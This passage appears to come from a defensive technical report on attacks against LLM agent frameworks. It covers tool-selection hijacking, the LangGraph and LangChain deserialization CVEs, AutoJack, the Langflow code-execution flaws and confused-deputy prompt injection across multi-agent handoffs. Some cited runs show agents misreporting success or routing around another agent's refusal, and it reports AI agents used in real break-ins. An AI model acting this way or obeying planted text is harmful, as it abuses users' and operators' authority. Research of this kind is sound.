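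Defences against prompt injection made little consistent difference. The researchers tried four of them on ten of the hijacked tools. Companions that ran before their targets succeeded in 78 percent of attempts without a defence, and in 60 percent with the defence that worked best against them, which uses special delimiters to mark tool results as data. For companions that ran after their targets, the success rate was slightly higher with that same defence (79 percent) than with none (73 percent). With only ten target tools, differences of this size may be due to chance.

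The researchers also tested IsolateGPT and ACE, two systems designed to isolate tools or plan tasks securely, and got a malicious tool past each. Most defences look for instructions or behaviour that don't fit the task, but these companion tools did fit, since after looking up a taxi fare it makes sense to call a tool that offers to add tax and a tip.

More capable models were easier to hijack in this study, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Companions that ran before their targets succeeded 75 percent of the time with GPT-4o, 58 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and 26 percent with Llama 4 Scout. The rate for Llama 4 Scout was low partly because that model often misunderstood how the tools depended on each other and made invalid calls. GPT-4o also wrote the malicious tools, which may have made them more effective against GPT-4o itself.

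Li and colleagues want frameworks to vet their tool collections automatically, but acknowledge that precise detection is difficult when a malicious tool also does something useful. Developers can reduce their exposure by refusing tools that only reformat or validate another tool's data, since ordinary code can usually do that job without being registered as a tool.

### Competing with thousands of tools

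A malicious tool can run alongside its target as a companion, or it can take the target's place so that the legitimate tool never runs. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of the second kind, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*.

The researchers studied agents with too many tools to show the model at once. A retriever searches the tool library for the descriptions closest to the user's request, five by default in these tests, and the model then picks one of those tools. A malicious tool's description therefore has to get the tool retrieved and then chosen. They assumed that the attacker could publish a tool but couldn't see the library, the users' exact requests, the retriever or the model.

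The tests used one library of 199 tools and another of 9,650, and ran hundreds of requests for each library on eight models. Without an attack, GPT-4o picked a suitable tool at least 98 percent of the time. When one malicious tool was added, GPT-4o picked it just over 96 percent of the time in the small library and about 85 percent in the large one. The attack's success rate was at least 70 percent across all eight models and both libraries.

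A large tool library offered little protection. The retriever ranked the single malicious description among its top five for at least 95 percent of requests, even with 9,650 benign ones in the library. Direct instructions to pick a tool succeeded far less often, at most 32 percent of the time against GPT-4o. The paper attributes this to retrieval, because text unrelated to the user's request rarely reaches the model.

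This also explains why the defences failed. Two methods that train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data left the success rate at 85 percent or higher, because the malicious descriptions contained no obvious instructions. Four detectors missed every malicious description written as fluent prose. They did better on descriptions that the researchers had adjusted word by word, where the best detector caught five of ten in the small library and two of ten in the large one.

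The experiment measured which tool name the model returned, and no tool ran. The prompt forced the model to choose exactly one of the five tools, so it couldn't call two and compare the answers. In a real agent, a policy check or a person could still stop the call. The shop could avoid having its agent choose between competing tools by letting it search only a library of tools that the developer has reviewed, with one tool for each job, but it would lose much of the convenience of an open marketplace.

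All eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026. A somewhat newer result comes second-hand from SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, which cites a January 2026 paper on automated tool poisoning that found success rates of up to 84.2 percent across 12 agents. Those tests also predate the models that most developers now use. Newer models may be better at ignoring planted instructions, but that would help less against a description that makes the malicious tool look like the best one for the job.

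## Flaws in saved state, file parsing and management interfaces

A misleading tool description works only if the model acts on it. An attacker can avoid relying on the model by attacking the code around the dispatcher. This code saves and reloads the agent's state and opens files that users send. It may also include a management interface, the web pages and network addresses through which developers build, test and configure agents.

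Someone who controls the saved state can decide what the agent does when it resumes. Control of the management interface may also allow them to change the agent's instructions, add tools or start programs on the server. Forged messages in a session history also bypass the model, but they can trigger only tools that the developer registered. Many flaws in the surrounding code are worse because they let an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine (remote code execution).

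In the shop, code running in the agent's process could take the payment key and send requests directly to the payment provider. The 100-dollar limit is checked before `issue_refund` runs, so it would not apply to those requests. Anderson's reference monitor has to check every attempt, and remote code execution allows attempts that bypass it.

### Unsafe deserialization

A running program keeps much of its data as objects, such as an order with an owner, a price and some functions that work on them. To save an object, the program serializes it, or turns it into text or bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the object. When the shop's agent waits overnight for a manager's approval, the framework serializes the conversation and the pending refund, and deserializes them in the morning.

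Some formats hold only plain values, such as numbers, strings and lists. Someone who tampers with a refund saved in such a format can change 40 dollars to 90, but loading the data doesn't run any code. Richer formats also record what kind of object to build, and some can include the name of a function that the program calls while rebuilding the object.

Deserialization is unsafe when a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker could have written, without restricting which objects or functions the data can refer to. The attacker's code may then run as soon as the program loads the data. Agent frameworks are particularly exposed because the state they save contains a lot of text from users, websites and tools.

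### LangGraph's checkpoint store

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes two flaws in LangGraph's checkpoint store that together allowed remote code execution. The first, CVE-2025-67644, was an SQL injection flaw in the component that saves checkpoints in an SQLite database. An application can filter saved checkpoints, for instance to find those of one user. LangGraph sent the filter's values to the database separately from the query text, as the safer version of the shop's order query does. But it put the field names into the query text, so an attacker who could choose a field name could change the query.

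The altered query could return a checkpoint that had never been in the database, and LangGraph deserialized it like any other. The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was in this deserialization step. LangGraph had extended its binary storage format, msgpack, so that saved data could name a Python function and supply an argument. When LangGraph loaded the data, it called that function without checking it against a list of permitted ones. An investigator who later searched the stored checkpoints wouldn't find the attacker's, because it existed only in the query's result.

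The attack worked only if developers hosted LangGraph themselves, used the SQLite component and let users control the filter passed to `get_state_history()`. The shop would have been vulnerable if it had a search page for old conversations that forwarded the browser's search fields unchanged, but this attack would have failed if the shop's server built the filter from the logged-in customer's ID. LangChain's managed hosting service, which uses PostgreSQL instead of SQLite, was not vulnerable. LangGraph's 50 million monthly downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many applications were at risk.

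The deserialization flaw alone was harder to exploit, because the attacker needed some other way to get data into the checkpoint store. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), the project's advisory treats the flaw as a post-compromise problem and reports no known exploitation.

Check Point reported both flaws to LangChain in November 2025, along with CVE-2026-27022, a similar injection in the component for the Redis database. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection three weeks later, so attackers could no longer chain the two flaws. It fixed the Redis injection in February 2026 and the deserialization flaw in March. Until then, an attacker with another way to write checkpoints could still have exploited the deserialization flaw.

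Developers need `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 or later, or `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2. For the deserialization flaw, Porat recommends `langgraph` 1.0.10 but says the fix came in version 4.0.1 of a separate package, `langgraph-checkpoint`, so checking both is safest.

The researchers also found that the SQLite and PostgreSQL components inserted some numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into queries. The code declared these values as integers, but Python doesn't enforce such declarations at runtime, so a string could have reached the query. LangChain changed those queries too.

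### User data that looked like a LangChain object

LangChain had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664, which Check Point's researchers call LangGrinch. LangChain marks its own objects in saved JSON with a reserved key. If a user's data contained the same key, LangChain didn't escape it when saving, and later loaded the data as one of its own objects.

Shahar Tal, Check Point's head of agentic security innovation, described an attack on LangChain in Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. The researchers asked an agent to call a tool with particular arguments. The request looked harmless, so a prompt injection filter might not have blocked it. When LangChain saved and reloaded the agent's memory, it created an object of a class the researchers had chosen. The attack didn't depend on any particular tool, but the agent had to save the attacker's data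 and load it again.

Tal called the result remote code execution, but Porat, who did the research with Tal, wrote in June 2026 that the JSON route studied in LangGrinch does not lead to code execution. Porat's statement is probably more reliable because it is more specific. The flaw was still serious, because an attacker could create certain LangChain objects and, under the old defaults, obtain secrets from the server's environment.

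LangChain fixed the flaw in December 2025, in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of its core package. These versions escape the reserved key, restrict which classes can be loaded by default, and read secrets from the environment only if the developer turns that on.

### One user's checkpoint, another user's session

A checkpoint flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework allowed prompt injection to lead to code execution. One user could inject content that put harmful data in a checkpoint. When another user rewound a session, the framework deserialized that data and could run the attacker's code on the server, according to morphic, who relies on The Register's report of Check Point's findings.

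The second user could trigger the attack without doing anything wrong. Separating users' conversations in the interface is therefore not enough if their checkpoints share a store and a server process. The first user doesn't need database access, because the framework saves the harmful data for them.

Microsoft hardened the framework against the attack and paid a $10,000 bounty. Tal said in the Claroty interview that Microsoft had overhauled its whole approach to serialization. Microsoft issued no CVE number because the framework was not yet generally available, so the flaw is weak evidence that applications in production are at risk.

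### CrewAI's PDF parser

An attacker can also reach vulnerable code by sending the agent a file. Check Point found that CrewAI used a PDF parser with a flaw that Tal says dates from about 2005. CrewAI's developers called a function to extract a document's text, and Tal thinks they didn't realise that the library also processed images, fonts, compressed data and embedded actions.

The attacker had to get the agent to open a crafted PDF, which would be easy at the shop if customers could send receipts as PDFs. The parser has to run before the model can read the text, so neither the model nor a filter on that text can stop the attack.

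Tal gave neither a CVE number nor a fixed version in the Claroty interview. The audit also listed a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. This may be the PDF flaw, since old file parsers often have such errors. Developers who use CrewAI to read PDFs should check which parser their installation includes and update it. They can also limit the damage from parser flaws by opening outsiders' files in a sandbox that has no access to the payment key.

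### AutoJack in AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio is an interface for building and testing AutoGen agents. Developers usually run it on their own computers, where it listens on localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Many development tools trust connections from localhost because outsiders normally can't make them.

In June 2026, Microsoft showed how a browsing agent on the same computer could undermine that trust. Its researchers called the attack AutoJack. In a development version, AutoGen Studio could start Model Context Protocol servers on request, but three protections failed:

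- AutoGen Studio accepted connections only from local pages, but a page opened by the agent's own browser could pass this check.
- The login system skipped the addresses used for MCP, because its designers expected the code there to perform its own check. That code didn't, so turning on login for the rest of the application made no difference.
- The connection request specified which program to start, and no allowlist restricted it to genuine MCP servers.

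A malicious web page could therefore start any program under the developer's account. In the researchers' demonstration, an agent built to summarise websites opened a page while following an ordinary request from its user. The page's script then launched the calculator on the developer's screen without another decision by the model.

The attack required a browsing agent and the vulnerable version of AutoGen Studio on the same machine. Microsoft never released the vulnerable MCP feature on PyPI, so only people who built AutoGen Studio from its public source code during a limited period were exposed. The released package exempted the MCP address from login but did not include the address itself.

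Microsoft's fix, commit `b047730`, requires the normal login for the MCP addresses. The server now stores the settings for starting a program, and a connection can refer to them only by an ID. Microsoft also advises developers to allow only listed programs to run as MCP servers, and to run the agent's browser under a separate user account or on a separate machine. A login is still useful on a service that only the local computer can reach, because an agent on that computer may be acting on an outsider's page.

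### Google's developer server

Released versions of Google's Agent Development Kit had a flaw in their management interface. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google Agent Development Kit (ADK)* (2026), a copy of the official record, describes the flaw, CVE-2026-4810, as combining code injection with missing authentication. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could run code on it without an account. Google rated the severity 9.3 out of 10.

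The flaw affected versions from 1.7.0 up to but not including 1.28.1, and the first alpha release of version 2. Google fixed it in 1.28.1 and 2.0.0a2. Developers have to redeploy their agents with the new version and update any local copies of ADK Web, the development interface.

*Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) describes a similar problem that Check Point found in ADK. A built-in development assistant accepted requests without a login and did not appear in the list of applications. Google's command for deploying an agent to its Cloud Run hosting service also published this assistant, so a developer could put it on the internet without knowing it existed. The assistant could write files, and Python code it generated could run when the server imported it, giving that code access to the server's keys and cloud credentials.

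According to The Register, Google at first disputed that this was a bug, then made changes and paid $3,133.70. Callahan calls the fix partial, and morphic found no Google advisory that confirmed the whole sequence. The finding had no CVE number the day after Check Point's talk, and the record for CVE-2026-4810 credits a different researcher. Check Point's finding may be a separate flaw or part of the same problem.

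Upgrading alone may therefore not be enough to secure the shop's agent. Its developers should also list the network addresses the deployed agent accepts requests on, and block any that customers don't need.

### Check Point's audit across frameworks

Porat and Tal presented these findings at Black Hat USA on August 5, 2026. The Register counted 11 vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK. Most were well-known types, including unsafe deserialization, path traversal and server-side request forgery.

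In the later Claroty interview, Tal gave a total of 21 findings and 12 CVE numbers. Press accounts attributed 11 vulnerabilities in the six frameworks to the talk. Tal's total is probably higher because it includes all the findings that the researchers reported to vendors, and the project also covered Cloudflare, the subject of a separate talk.

At least two of the 11 vulnerabilities in the talk, in ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework, had no CVE number the day after it. If each number covers one flaw, at most nine of the 12 CVE numbers belong to vulnerabilities in the talk, unless vendors assigned more numbers later. The others presumably cover findings among the wider 21.

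The researchers started with Cloudflare's Code Mode, which runs programs written by models, and found flaws in the underlying Workers system. Workers is supposed to isolate customers who share a machine. Tal said that an attacker could get secrets belonging to any customer running Cloudflare code by sending JavaScript to a worker, which is a normal use of the service. Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws and paid bounties, but published no CVE numbers or advisory. Tal said the company attributed this to project policy.

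Cloudflare could repair its own servers, but other companies run the same software themselves. Tal dated the repaired version to mid-June 2026. A company that had pinned its installation to a January version would get no automatic warning, because security scanners rely largely on published advisories and CVE numbers. The missing CVE numbers for ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework cause the same problem, although fewer people were likely to be using Microsoft's unfinished product.

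The researchers found a significant flaw in nearly every framework they examined. This is good evidence that popular frameworks had received too little scrutiny, and it matters for how to divide the blame when an agent fails. However, it is a poor measure of how many agents were open to attack. The LangGraph chain required a particular storage component and a filter that users could control, although Tal said that a flaw in a framework affects every agent built on it, with no preconditions.

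Tal said most of the repairs were simple and often just added a missing check. Tal expected AI tools to find and fix many such flaws but thought most important projects would take one to three years to adopt them.

### Langflow's repeated flaws

Langflow, one of the tools AgentLens tested, shows how the same weakness can return after a repair. Users can write custom components in Python, and the server checks their code through an endpoint, a network address that accepts a particular kind of request. The endpoint executed the code it was only supposed to check.

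Until version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, anyone who could reach the server could use the endpoint without logging in. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) records that the flaw became public on April 7, 2025, and that CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5.

In July 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed CVE-2026-8481 in the same endpoint. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), the endpoint still ran Python code without a sandbox and with full server privileges, but attackers now had to log in. The earlier fix had evidently restricted access without making the execution safe. The newer flaw has a severity score of 9.9, against 9.8 for the earlier one, because it is rated as able to cause harm beyond Langflow.

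AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)* describes another code injection flaw in that endpoint, also fixed in version 1.10.1. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* adds that logged-in users might bypass the restrictions on custom components.

Requiring a login doesn't protect Langflow when automatic login is on, because every visitor then gets superuser rights, meaning full administrative control, without entering a password. The feature is meant for development, but it was still on by default in version 1.12.8. CVE-2026-9198 combined automatic login with the code-validation flaw, so an attacker again needed no account. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) reported in August that attackers were already exploiting it.

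IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reports that an earlier repair of this kind of gap in Langflow was incomplete. The code listed the login modes in which callers to an MCP project needed a key, but left out the default mode. When a feature called MCP Composer was on, it treated callers without a login as the superuser. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the code would have listed the exempt modes and required a key in all others.

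IBM's bulletin of October 28, 2026 disclosed four more flaws and again attributed one to an incomplete fix of automatic login. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that two of the four were critical and required no account. One allowed attackers to bypass authentication, and the other allowed them to run code. The remaining two required an account. One of these could let an attacker make Langflow's assistant generate or submit a component that ran commands on the server.

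| Flaw | What went wrong? | Did an attacker need an account? | First fixed version | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The code-validation endpoint ran submitted code | No | 1.3.0 | On CISA's list since May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | A picture download could return other files, including the key that signs logins | No | 1.7.1 | Attack requests in August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-8481 | The code-validation endpoint still ran submitted code | Yes | 1.10.1 | Part of the CVE-2026-9198 chain |
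| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gave strangers access to that endpoint | No, with automatic login on | 1.10.1 for the code-validation flaw | On CISA's list since August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Authentication could be bypassed | No | 1.13.0 | Not on CISA's list on October 30 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Attackers could make the server run code | No | 1.13.0 | Not on CISA's list on October 30 |

The four flaws in the October bulletin affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM offers no workaround, so the only fix is version 1.13.0, which also turns automatic login off by default. Developers can't choose a safe version by release date alone, because 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0.

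A public testing module uses the authentication bypass to list a Langflow server's tools, but it doesn't run any code. Its author tested it with automatic login on. IBM doesn't state whether turning automatic login off protects an older server, so developers can't assume that doing so is a substitute for upgrading.

### Attacks on Langflow servers

Attackers have continued to target both the old and new flaws. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported exploitation of CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that lets strangers run code, on September 1. *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported further attempts against a critical Langflow flaw in October.

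Some of the evidence shows only attempted attacks. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 network addresses that sent matching attack requests between August 19 and 31, but this count doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable. In a post that Intruder reproduces, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported nearly 4,000 connection attempts for CVE-2025-3248 in one week of September.

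Other posts that Intruder collected describe a more serious case from July 2026, a ransomware operation called JadePuffer that the security company Sysdig documented. An AI agent broke in through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than a year. When one of its attempts failed, the agent corrected the error and tried again within 31 seconds.

In November, the security company VulnCheck caught an attacker using the same flaw against one of its decoy servers, according to the same collection of posts. The attacker targeted the AI provider and cloud keys that Langflow stores, and found a way to decrypt them on the decoy. Microsoft had already linked the attacker's network address to an AI agent that searched GitHub for leaked secrets.

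For the file-reading flaw, CrowdSec tells owners to upgrade Langflow and then replace the key that signs its logins. Upgrading doesn't invalidate the old key, so an attacker who has already copied it could still create valid logins on the repaired server.

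## Actions passed from one agent to another

An attacker with a stolen login key can give an agent orders directly. When several agents share the work, an attacker may not need a key, because one agent can pass the attacker's request to another that has the tool to carry it out.

In a handoff, the receiving agent often has tools that the sender lacks, which is usually the reason for the transfer. Its model may also treat the sender's message as a trusted instruction, even if text from an untrusted source influenced it. The security failure occurs when the receiving agent uses its own authority to carry out a request without checking whether the user asked for that action and is authorized to request it.

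### Borrowed authority in the shop

Suppose the shop splits its support agent in two. A browsing agent reads web pages, such as couriers' delivery reports, and has no refund tool. A billing agent has `issue_refund` and doesn't read web pages. This looks like a sensible use of least privilege, since the agent most exposed to strangers' text can't issue refunds.

A customer asks about a late parcel and supplies a link to a tracking page where an attacker has planted text. Each step that follows looks permitted:

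1. The browsing agent opens the page, which is its job.
2. Its model, misled by the page, reports that the courier has confirmed damage to order A-2077 and that the shop owes the buyer 90 dollars.
3. The browsing agent hands the case to the billing agent. The developer allows this because some delivery problems do end in refunds.
4. The billing agent refunds 90 dollars, which is under the shop's limit, and the payment provider accepts the shop's key.

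Neither agent exceeded its permissions, yet a web page caused a payment. The browsing agent used the billing agent's authority, much as the Tymshare user used the compiler's. Nobody checked whether the customer in the conversation had asked for a refund on A-2077 or owned that order.

The handoff also hides where text came from. A single agent would have had the web page in its history, as the result of a browsing tool, but the billing agent may get only another agent's summary, with no sign of which words came from the page.

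### Tests on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks: AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent, CrewAI with its default manager, and MetaGPT with its data analysis agent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models didn't work with CrewAI.

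In each test, a user made an innocent request to view a file or web page containing planted text that imitated an error report. Agents use such reports to decide what to do next, so an agent that only reads files can pass on a fake one and lead another agent to run code. Triedman and colleagues, borrowing Hardy's term, call the first agent a confused deputy because it makes the attacker's request look like output from a trusted agent.

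The table shows how often a malicious web page led the system to run a program that would have given an outsider control of the machine. Each web page figure comes from about 60 runs. The last row shows the average across the frameworks when the user asked directly for the harmful action.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
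| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45 to 64 percent for this attack. That is too low for AutoGen, whose rates in the table average 67 to 77 percent. The paper appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files.

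Systems running on GPT-4o never ran the program when a user asked for it directly, but the web page succeeded against them in more than half of the runs. The logs show how a system could act even when individual agents resisted. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a warning not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the manager, which then told it to run the program. The paper doesn't report how often such cases occurred, but they show that an agent's refusal stops only its own part of a task, and the rest of the system may keep looking for another way to finish.

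A fixed order of agents didn't help either. The models could not choose which agent ran next, but the sequence still included an agent that ran code based on what earlier agents had reported.

Container isolation offered only partial protection because data inside the container was still exposed. With GPT-4o running all of CrewAI's agents, a malicious file caused the system to send out personal data in 37 percent of runs, and a malicious web page did so in 27 percent.

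The attack that Triedman and colleagues describe is probably better understood as indirect prompt injection adapted to the way agents report to each other, since it also relies on planted text that changes what models do. They present it as a new kind of attack because three older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, but three templates are a narrow comparison.

### Evidence from 2026 models

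Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on 2026 models. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) presents separate demonstrations of the same kind of attack, but it also predates those models.

The closest more recent study is *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), which tested Claude Code and Codex, coding agents in which a main agent can delegate work to sub-agents on cheaper models. The main and cheaper models were Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The agents answered questions about 180 fictional facts using a store of files that included forged records. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they were older than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

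The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed the forgery, depending on which model read the files.

| | Main agent | Weaker sub-agent | Equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, several forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, forged expert's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, forged expert's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did little harm when the sub-agent was as capable as the main agent, but a weaker sub-agent lost information. When Opus 5 read the forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time, whereas Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in its summaries in only 96 of 180 runs. In 21 of those 96 runs, the main agent accepted the forgery despite the warning.

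Some forgeries fooled the strong model without delegation. Codex's main agent accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 runs. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The forgeries also failed in a code repository, where an agent could quickly check the original.

So newer models may be much better at ignoring planted instructions, yet still pass on false facts that look like ordinary records. The attacker in the shop needs only a false fact, because a billing agent that accepts the courier's damage report will issue the refund without being told to. But Wang and Mannby forced the main agents to delegate and measured wrong answers, not actions, so their study can't show how often a 2026 system would run a harmful program.

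In a smaller test, warning the system that the files might be unreliable reduced wrong answers from 15 in 40 to one, and requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced them to three. The difference between the two precautions could be due to chance.

### Agent cards and Agent2Agent

The shop's developer chose both of its agents, whereas Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. A2A is an open protocol that came from Google and reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Each agent advertises itself in an agent card, which, according to Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, contains the agent's name, description, version, interfaces and skills.

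*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that hosts the protocol, warns that the card's text goes into the model's context. The protocol describes skills only through names, tags and examples, so developers must either write their own routing table or let a model match tasks to agents. If a model does the matching, the card's author can influence its choice, just as the author of a poisoned tool description can. A malicious agent may then receive the whole task, not just the arguments of one call as a malicious tool would.

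At the SecTor security conference in 2025, Stav Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* demonstrated that hidden instructions in a card could steer the agent that delegates tasks. Cohen described data theft, phishing and denial of service as possible results, all of which looked like normal operation to the user. The demonstration doesn't show how often such a card would succeed.

LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* argues that an agent can attract tasks by exaggerating its abilities in its agent card, even without hidden instructions, because the delegating agent judges candidates only by their cards. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a simulated hotel booking in which the delegating agent's model received the customer's request together with every stored agent card. The request included payment card details, so a malicious agent card was in the same input as the data it could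 help steal.

Vetting agent cards doesn't cover the messages agents send later. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious agent could hide instructions among ordinary replies in an established A2A session. Agents remember earlier messages in a session, so the attacker can work gradually.

An A2A endpoint also needs the same protection as any other server endpoint. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes CVE-2026-19286, a flaw in Langflow that allowed remote code execution through its public A2A endpoint. The attack worked only if A2A was enabled and an agent flow required no login. IBM disclosed the flaw in August 2026, and a fix is available.

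### Agent discovery in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other when one can't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how a low-privileged user could exploit this.

Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's, and planted text in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. That agent could only read and categorise tickets, but it called another agent that could edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

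The default settings allowed this. Agents that a company published to the same channel joined the same team and were discoverable to each other, and both available models supported discovery. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello likewise said that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI".

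The attack worked only when the tools ran without supervision. AppOmni recommends that a person review any action that changes records or sends email, and that companies divide agents into teams by task. AppOmni sells software to monitor agents, but customers can change these settings without it.

### A public agent with a trusted account

Google's repository for ADK had a similar problem. A public agent labelled and commented on code changes that anyone could submit. More powerful agents started only when a trusted contributor posted a particular kind of comment. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that text in a submitted change could make the public agent post such a comment.

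The comment passed the check because Google had given the public agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status. An attacker could then obtain a token that allowed them to edit other people's comments and code reviews, and so make it look as if someone had reviewed and approved malicious code. Google soon added more agents with the same weakness, and these had access to a long-lived token and a cloud key.

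Google hardened the repository and removed the newer workflows by July 2026. It paid no reward for the first report because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change. Google said a further internal review reduced the impact of the second. Lisichkin had tested the first attack in a copy of Google's set-up.

Pillar Security, Lisichkin's employer, calls this the first real-world case of one agent exploiting another in production. The abstract of Lisichkin's conference poster, *I'll just call you*, describes it as "one of the first documented" cases. That wording is safer because Costello's ServiceNow findings were public nine months earlier.

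### Carrying the user's permissions with the task

One remedy is to send the original user's permissions along with the task, so that the receiving agent can't use its full authority. In the shop, the login system could issue a signed permission that allows this customer a refund of up to 40 dollars on order A-1042 and expires when the case closes. The billing agent would pass this permission to the refund function, which would reject a refund on A-2077 whatever the browsing agent had reported.

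A2A provides only part of this. An agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation, and agents further up the chain can pass the request along until it reaches a person. But A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Its rules do forbid agents from assuming that a permission extends to later messages in the same task. Ghumare adds that credentials should travel outside the chain of messages, because every agent in the chain could otherwise read them.

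AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity tools for agents, proposes a permission that names the user, the agents acting for that user, the task, the action and the resource. Each handoff between agents could only narrow this permission. AGNTCY doesn't yet issue such permissions.

A2A messages also have no field for the operation the sender wants. The request is free text, so a policy check between two agents has no operation name to compare with its rules. AGNTCY suggests adding a declared operation to the message, such as a refund on one order. The declaration may only restrict the sender's existing authority, since otherwise a misled agent could gain more authority just by claiming it.

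Passing a user's permissions from one agent to another isn't enough unless those permissions are narrow, as the ServiceNow case shows. Its agents already ran with the permissions of the user who started the task, but that user was an administrator, so the system carried out a low-privileged user's request with administrator rights. A permission limited to categorising one ticket would have stopped the copying. However, someone has to set that limit, and AGNTCY acknowledges that software can't check a tool call against an objective written in ordinary prose.

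### Why an authenticated agent can still pass on hostile text

Authentication establishes which agent sent a message. A2A allows publishers to sign their agent cards, so a client can detect an altered card, or a copy of a trusted one with a different address. AGNTCY issues badges that let other organisations verify who published an agent. Ghumare and AGNTCY both point out that whether to trust that publisher is a separate decision.

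Neither measure reveals where the content of a message came from. Authentication keeps out impostors, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from misleading a legitimate agent. The shop's browsing agent could sign its report about A-2077 with a valid key even though the claim came from an attacker's page. In Google's repository, GitHub correctly identified the account that posted the comment, but the check failed because an outsider could influence what that account wrote.

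A trusted identity can even worsen the problem by making the message more credible. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how a sub-agent's stated identity can affect how much authority a main agent gives it. In one test with GPT-5.6 models, the main agent asked a second sub-agent to verify a rule that the first had written. The second sub-agent checked the rule's wording and position but not its effect on security. Review by a second agent is useful only if it examines whether the action is safe.

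### Limiting who may hand off to whom

Developers can also remove handoffs that the application doesn't need. The shop could stop the browsing agent from contacting the billing agent and have it return answers only to a reception agent, which talks to the customer. This follows AppOmni's advice to keep agents in separate teams, so that a successful attack can reach only the tools within one team.

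The restriction also has to cover indirect routes, since the reception agent could pass the browsing agent's false report on to the billing agent. Shared comments, tickets and files can create the same kind of route. Google's public agent created one by posting a comment, and a list of permitted handoffs in the framework would not have included it because the two agents communicated through GitHub.

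Lisichkin therefore recommends letting an agent trigger a more powerful one only if the request passes a check that prompt injection can't forge. For the shop, that could be the customer pressing a refund button while logged in. The shop would lose some convenience, because the browsing agent could no longer start a refund when it finds a real delivery problem.

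## Whether the model, the framework or the application is at fault

The shop's developers could have stopped the payment on order A-2077 by adding a refund button. The company that trained the model could also have prevented it by making the model harder to mislead, and the framework's developers could have done so by building handoffs that record where text came from. Researchers disagree about who deserves most of the blame when an agent does harm.

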